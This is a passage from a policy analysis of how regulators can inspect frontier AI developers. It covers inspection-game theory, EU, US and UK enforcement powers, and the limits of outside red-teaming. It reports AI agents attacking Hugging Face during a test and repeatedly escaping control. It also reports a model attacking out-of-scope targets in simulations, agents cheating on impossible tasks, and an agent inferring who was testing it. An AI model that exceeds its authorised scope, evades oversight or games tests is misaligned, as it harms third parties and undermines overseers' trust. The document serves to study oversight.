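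Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. The experiment assigned them at random, whereas the regulator normally chose plants it suspected of polluting. It inspected half the plants less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator had chosen cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a simulation built on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections did little. They also judged that the regulator knew too little about who was polluting. 3ie reports that better audits did lower pollution in a companion experiment.

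An inspection can also change a company's behaviour without any threat, by pointing out something that its managers had missed. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. Levine (2012), testifying to Congress under the same title, reported that the inspected firms later had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs. The researchers counted insurance claims rather than the firms' own injury logs, because an inspection often makes a firm record more of its injuries.

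A US Department of Labor review rated this evidence moderate because the researchers chose the comparison firms by matching rather than by lottery. The same three economists ran a much larger study of 13,251 American workplaces, in which a federal lottery decided which ones were inspected. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports 3 per cent fewer serious injuries, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger study is probably the better guide, although inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which would make the measured effect smaller.

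Neither study measures deterrence, because both compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, and all the firms faced a possible inspection before the draw. Levine told Congress that the Californian method could not measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. Olken's study therefore remains the best evidence here that a threat works before anyone arrives.

### From hundreds of villages to a few developers

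Olken's results suggest that a regulator of AI companies should tell developers in advance that inspections will come, and make some early so that they believe it. It should look for evidence that would support a penalty, since a developer can tolerate a report about missing paperwork. It should also expect developers to move risky work where inspectors don't look, much as the village officials responded to audits by hiring relatives. If it inspected only released models, for example, developers would have a reason to do more of that work with unreleased ones.

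Employees might respond to the threat of inspection too. Olken had also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed his data in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that the invitations reduced missing spending in villages with no audit due, but not where auditors were coming, perhaps because villagers left the checking to the auditors. Staff at an AI company who expect inspectors to find a problem may likewise be slower to report it, though nobody has tested this.

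Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to AI developers. Olken studied hundreds of villages, so he could detect a change of a few percentage points. Suppose instead that there are five developers, each has one opportunity a year to break an important rule, and each takes it 5 per cent of the time. That makes one violation every four years on average. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.6, inspectors would find one about every 13 years. A regulator could not tell from such a record whether its inspections were working or whether the violation rate had doubled.

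Dividing inspections among so few companies is also difficult. Game theorists have studied the problem since at least 1994, when Kilgour and Avenhaus asked how an inspector should share limited resources among several independent parties, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). In the running example, each developer complies only if its chance of inspection is at least 50 per cent. A regulator that can make two inspections a year for five developers can give each only a 40 per cent chance, which deters none of them. If it divides the inspections among only four, it deters those four but not the fifth. A third inspection would deter all five. A small increase in staff can therefore have a large effect or very little, depending on how many inspections the regulator can already make.

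The lesson from Gujarat about following suspicions also needs adjusting. A regulator watching five companies hardly needs to choose among them, so it mostly chooses which models, dates and records to examine. Leads will help, but many will come from the developer, which could steer inspectors by what it reports. Keeping some inspections random would limit that influence, even if random inspections find less.

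The biggest difference is that an AI inspector has no independent measure of what happened during a training run, whereas Olken's engineers could dig up a road and see how much gravel was in it. The firms in the Californian study had 34 employees on average, but a frontier developer has lawyers and engineers who can study the inspector's habits. The developer is more like the calculating opponent in Dresher's game than a village head is, so the theory may fit AI companies better than it fits the places where economists have tested inspections.

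### Where the threat has no hold

A penalty can deter only what someone decides to do. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should break into Hugging Face, so a larger penalty for the attack could not have deterred it. It might have influenced an earlier decision, such as how closely to monitor the agents or whether to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, but only if the law punishes developers for failures they should have noticed. The gain b is then the money and time they save by not looking. If the law punishes managers only for what they knew, they have a reason to know less, and a heavier penalty strengthens that reason.

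For failures that nobody knew about, an inspector is useful mainly as another person who might notice them. The Californian study gives some support to this, since Levine and colleagues thought the inspected firms might have improved partly because inspectors gave them information. The larger federal study suggests the benefit may be small.

Deterrence also fails when the harm is too great to repair. A company can't pay more than it owns, so F is limited, but the damage from a model that helped someone start an epidemic might not be. The inspection game also assumes that finding a violation prevents the loss. If inspectors find out after thieves have copied a model's weights, or after agents have got into another company's servers, they may be able to punish the developer but can't undo the harm. A regulator might tolerate a violation rate of 5 per cent for late paperwork, but for a release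 that could kill thousands of people it needs the power to check first and withhold permission, as in the licensing regime that Wills proposes.

A race between developers raises the other side of the condition, the gain from a violation. If being first to market with a new model is worth $10 billion, a loss of $1 billion doesn't deter a developer even when detection is certain. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.6, F would have to exceed $33 billion to deter it, and statutory fines for AI developers are far smaller.

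The regulator could instead take away what the developer gained, for example by ordering it to withdraw the model. This makes F rise with b, but it isn't enough when detection is poor. If pq is 0.3, the regulator would have to add a fine of more than $23 billion to the lost $10 billion, compared with about $1.1 billion if pq were 0.9.

Inspections might also reduce b, the developer's gain from cutting corners in a race. Part of that gain is protection against rivals that may be cutting the same corners. If each developer believed that inspectors would catch the others, it would have less to fear from complying. This would require inspecting every serious competitor, including those in other countries, where the regulator may have no right of entry.

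## Legal powers to inspect and to punish

The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers to test frontier models than any American or British authority, but its officials have no right to enter OpenAI's and Anthropic's main offices in San Francisco. California can sue both companies and demand their records, but its law on frontier developers doesn't give any agency the right to test a model. The American and British government institutes have skilled testers but can't compel a developer to do anything. In December 2026, the four compare as follows.

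| Authority | What it can demand | Entering premises or testing models | Stopping a release | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for models | Documents, information, and access to the model, its weights and its source code | It can require access for testing but can't enter premises | It can keep a model off the EU market | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
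| California attorney general | Records, by subpoena | Neither | Only through a court | A court order to comply, then punishment for contempt |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing | It tests by agreement | No | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | It tests by agreement | No | Nothing |

### How the EU's powers escalate

The AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. It puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

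Escalation can start with a warning from scientists. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, as the European Commission's *Article 90* explains. The office does not have to act on an alert. More than half of the members must vote for one, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. On a panel of 60 that means at least 31 votes, so an alert would probably come too late to affect an incident as short as the three-day attack on Hugging Face.

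Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. The Commission doesn't have to wait for an alert or suspect a violation. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for supplying incorrect information. The developer must reply, and remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it.

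The developer does the searching, though, and OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows that an honest search can miss something. The Commission can fine developers for negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, which gives managers a reason to search thoroughly before they answer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered by request is insufficient. A developer can therefore expect to avoid an evaluation by answering fully rather than stalling or giving incomplete answers. This follows the logic of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, in which regulators escalate when milder measures fail.

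This sequence weakens deterrence. The chance of an evaluation depends partly on how convincing the developer's paperwork is, and a company with good lawyers may be able to keep that chance low. The AI Office can't pick developers at random for compliance evaluations, because a complete set of answers would remove its grounds for one.

The office can evaluate the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to investigate the risk itself, even if it has no complaint about earlier answers. The Act mentions an expert alert as a particular reason for doing so but doesn't require one. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation.

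### What an evaluation could involve

An evaluation could give the AI Office more access to a model than almost any outside tester has had. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

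The rules also cover less obvious forms of obstruction. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, so that a developer can't comply by offering access too slow for serious testing. It can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity. A developer that read those logs would learn which weaknesses interested the testers and could prepare for their next visit.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can keep a standing list of them. Choosing from the list requires no new selection procedure, which would save time in an emergency. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointing nonprofits such as METR, which have worked with most of the leading companies.

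### Orders and fines

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them legally binding and then close the matter.

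The procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. But developers don't need permission to launch a model, though they would under Wills's licensing regime, so the AI Office has to assemble its case before the launch date.

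Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover under €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If its chance of being inspected and caught were 30 per cent, the expected fine would be at most €180 million, which would not deter a violation worth more than that. Fast growth weakens the penalty further. If turnover had tripled since the previous year, the maximum fine would be 1 per cent of current turnover.

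The same maximum fine applies to breaking a safety duty, giving misleading information and refusing access to a model. Refusal is itself a violation, as it was for North Korea in 1993, so the Commission can punish it without proving what the developer was hiding. However, a developer that expected testers to find something very damaging might prefer to refuse and pay the fine. An order to keep the model off the market would be a stronger response because it could cost the developer far more. To issue one, the Commission would need initial evidence of a violation. It might argue that the refusal counts as that evidence, but nobody has yet tried that argument in court.

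Punishment would also take time. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A manager who approved a risky launch may have left the company long before it pays.

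### Where the European powers stop

None of these powers over models lets officials enter a building. A recent amendment gave them a right of entry when they check AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots rather than the models they run on. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. These seem to include ChatGPT.

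For these systems, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, calling in the police if necessary, though in some countries the office may first need a judge's authorisation. The office can also order a company to retain its records, which would stop logs from expiring during legal negotiations.

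The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, but most of the researchers and training records that would interest an inspector are probably in California. Article 75a also allows remote inspections, but these depend more on the company's cooperation.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it applies less to models that a developer never sells. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Two OpenAI models were behind the Hugging Face attack, and the AI Office probably has a stronger claim over GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, than over the unreleased prototype. If the exemption covers the prototype, the Act is weakest during internal deployment.

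### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It used them within the month. According to Mondaq, it asked developers about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

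Mondaq dates these requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer one falsely. Article 91 gives model developers no option to ignore a request, so they had to reply.

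By 9 November all of them had replied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that day that the AI Office was analysing the replies and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

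Nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission was still asking companies how many incidents had occurred. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible.

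The office may not be ready to go much further. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

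### Three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

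SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's own promises. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law requires no outside audit and gives officials no right to enter a laboratory or run tests. They depend on the company's reports, on employees who use the law's whistleblower protections, and on general powers such as the subpoena. In late 2025 the attorney general announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which suggests that his office lacked staff who could interpret technical evidence.

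SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless the incident fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody may not qualify, so the law may not have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face, even though that attack is an obvious candidate for one.

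New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for the reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

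Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks by providing for independent audits every year from 2028. The audits will be scheduled, but they could still help for-cause inspections by creating a yearly record that an investigator can compare with the company's logs after an incident.

Such penalties alone would mean little to a company that gained $300 million by launching early. A state law may have more effect if a violation helps the attorney general obtain a court order or damages the company's standing with customers and investors.

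### Institutes that test without powers

The UK AI Security Institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, answer a question, let staff into a building or delay a launch. A company that refuses faces no legal penalty, although it would lose the institute's help in finding flaws. The institute's influence therefore depends on whether developers value that help and whether they expect ministers to act on a warning.

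The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is in much the same position. Four senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to establish it permanently in law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act would also widen the government's authority to hire technical experts and pay for new red-teaming tools. The standards it describes are voluntary, so the bill would strengthen the government's capacity to test AI systems without giving it a legal right to impose tests on developers.

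### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would break its word and perhaps annoy the president, which could hurt a firm that wants government contracts. But this penalty depends on one person's attention, and a developer can't easily predict when it would apply.

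The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced on 23 July, is the most developed proposal for binding rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

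The government would license competing private "verifiers" to do the checking and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model. Fathom welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Without such middle steps, the bill would have the flaw that Ayres and Braithwaite warned about.

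The bill's sponsors also want uniform national rules in place of differing state laws. An earlier draft by two of them, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal law like that could remove duties that California and New York already impose, so its overall effect on oversight would depend on what replaced them.

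On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce. Developers would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Launching a model three months early without the required tests would cost about $22.5 million if the authorities treated it as one continuing violation. That is less than a tenth of the $300 million gain in the earlier example, so the penalty would not deter the developer even if detection were certain.

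Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, describe the AI Kill Switch Act as requiring certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Regulators would still need some way to check that the shutdown worked.

Other proposals would have the government test models itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that proposes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If the law required such testing before release, the government would no longer need a developer's permission, but it would have to decide what happens if testing runs late.

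Developers will want a deadline for testing, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a product indefinitely. But a deadline may let them release an untested model simply by waiting. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and the agency has three teams that each need six weeks for a thorough test. The teams could finish only 26 of the 30 tests needed each year, even if the launches were evenly spaced, so four models would reach the public untested. A developer could improve its odds of avoiding a test by launching when it knew the teams were busy.

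A developer could also use up the testing period by giving access slowly. Legislators could reduce this problem by starting the period only when the testers confirm that they have everything they need, and by letting the agency extend it when they find something serious. Legislators could instead forbid release until the agency approves it. Both approaches need enough staff to work, but under the second a shortage of testers would slow the whole industry.

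The powers in these bills will take effect only if the bills become law. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The federal investigation and California's lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already use its powers under general consumer law against AI developers. An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

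The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and a court can enforce those demands. But under its main statute, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually seeks an order against the practice and can ask for penalties if the company later breaks that order. The reports of this investigation don't describe any conclusion that a company broke the law.

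California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and the other for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general law that existed long before SB 53.

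OpenAI has said that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted failing to monitor them in ways its own researchers considered important. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, had poor security, discouraged employees from raising concerns and stonewalled the state's investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

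The complaint also states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If so, a state with subpoena power learned something that voluntary disclosure had not revealed. The number is still OpenAI's own count, as reported by the state, and IBTimes UK points out that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

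OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on whether the company broke the law.

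California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every affected person, but it would take 400,000 violations to reach $1 billion. The state's other demands could matter more to OpenAI. It wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

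A judge's order could be specific, and OpenAI would risk contempt of court if it disobeyed. Before any trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. These demands and questions would bring California closer to inspecting OpenAI than anything in SB 53.

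## How much adversarial testing outsiders can do

A judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but someone still has to find out how those models fail. To do that, an outside red team needs skilled people, computing power, time before release, access to the model with its safeguards on and off, and tests the developer hasn't seen.

A testing team's skills have to match what it is testing. The auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team can't audit a role in the development team if it has no counterpart to that role. Similarly, a red teamer who has never worked in a virology laboratory will struggle to judge whether a model's advice would be useful in one.

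Testers need time because they find flaws by trial and error. If a team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day, it has a 23 per cent chance of finding it in one week and a 79 per cent chance in six weeks. A short testing window therefore lowers q, the chance that a check finds a problem that exists. Real teams probably gain less from extra weeks than this example suggests, because they try their best ideas first.

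More computing power also allows more attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting an agent use more computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute cautioned that low-budget tests could lead policymakers to underestimate models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

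Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards, to measure what it can do and how much the safeguards prevent. Suppose a model completes 60 per cent of a set of harmful tasks without safeguards and 2 per cent with them. The 60 per cent figure matters because anyone who stole the weights could use the model without safeguards, as could the developer's own staff. The 2 per cent figure applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that defeated the safeguards of the best-defended systems, so a low score from a team working by hand may understate the risk.

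### Staff, money and time

AISI is much larger than its American counterpart. DSIT, the British government department responsible for it, reported that by spring 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million. AISI's staff work on several subjects, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, AI's influence on people, and oversight of agents. If AISI divided 100 people evenly among five subjects, each subject would have 20 people to cover every developer.

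The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million, including part of a government loan, and estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

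The American centre has still done a lot of testing. In May, when it was called CAISI, it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. But in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, and in November it still had no permanent leader. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their main summer models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. This may understate the centre's work, since it can test in classified settings.

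IFP, an American think tank, estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the eventual figure will be closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that the experts who can test models would easily earn more in private companies. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", which would bring in current skills, but staff would keep leaving.

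The EU's AI Office probably depends heavily on contractors such as METR until its own secure testing environments are ready. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a nonprofit can examine several developers at once if they cooperate.

Testing windows range from days to months. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The Star reports that no other government body outside the United States had access to test it. Apollo Research is due to spend four months working inside OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. A team with only a few days may have time to run the tests it brought but not to follow up a strange result.

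### What the British institute found

AISI's cyber evaluation has two parts. The first is a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. At the expert level, Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon overtook it with 71.4 per cent.

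The second part uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack without help. AISI reported a significant improvement on these with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 later completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company in two of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the intrusion, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often, since the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 3 and 56 per cent.

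Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets it had not been told to attack. The institute placed it in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

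The increase is worrying even though the simulation doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. A customer who switches from Sol to Astra might reasonably assume that a more capable model follows instructions at least as well. Early customers had Astra before they could read AISI's own account of the test, which came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and began releasing the model.

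### Tests that wear out

A private test set is a kind of reserve capacity that can lose its value with use. When testers run a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions. Its staff could then train the next model on similar ones, deliberately or by accident. Publishing examples to explain a result exposes them to everyone. An agent under test can also learn about its testers. In April, AISI reported that an agent inside an isolated environment had worked out which organisation was running it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

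SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems that developers long used to compare their models, shows how exposure can make a test less reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit concluding that the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes two faults that the audit found. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

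The two faults make each other worse. A capable model that has never seen a faulty problem may solve it correctly and be marked wrong, while a model that remembers the expected answer passes. Among high-scoring models, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

Testers can check whether a model has already seen their old tasks by mixing them with new ones of similar difficulty. If the model solves 36 of 40 old tasks but only 6 of 10 new ones, it may have seen the old ones. But with so few new tasks, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 25, so a firmer answer requires using more of the tasks held in reserve. Testers face much the same choice as Dresher's inspector, who has to decide whether to use an inspection now or save it.

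Keeping tests secret also makes their mistakes harder to find, because fewer people can check them. Even published tests contain many mistakes. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they attacked Hugging Face, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. If a private test had the same proportion of impossible tasks, its owners could misread the results for years.

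### Models that outgrow the tests

Even a test that no one has seen in advance can lose its value if its tasks become too easy for new models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so the model's actual horizon could be much longer.

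Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to do them first. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 200 hours each and asked three experts to complete every one, the work would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 200 in about 15 months, so METR would have to keep making new tasks.

Some long tasks are easier to score, such as those in MirrorCode, a test built by METR and Epoch AI in which an agent recreates a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete versions that would take a person weeks. But METR found agents noticeably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, and those abilities are harder to score automatically. Testers may therefore have few tests of the abilities that would matter most if an agent tried to escape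 control, even if they have many long programming tests.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August. It set the formal scope at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later.

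On the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit, the researchers received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a broader search for agents that had used the main unauthorised message board. The extra time let the researchers correct mistakes. For example, they had thought a recurring term in the messages meant a phase of a project, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

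The three researchers couldn't read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than six working days to read at a normal pace, so each researcher could have finished perhaps one transcript.

They had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked samples by hand. METR described these agents as significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and so to describe malicious acts too favourably. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the research agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident,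 or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers were relying on a participant to analyse the evidence. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The findings still have some value. The team traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board. The findings are a better guide to the broad course of events than to the motives of particular agents, because conclusions about motives depend more on the AI readers' interpretation.

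The analysis of this one incident used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. That sum, which excludes salaries, is 4 per cent of the American centre's yearly appropriation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

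### Accidents during outside tests

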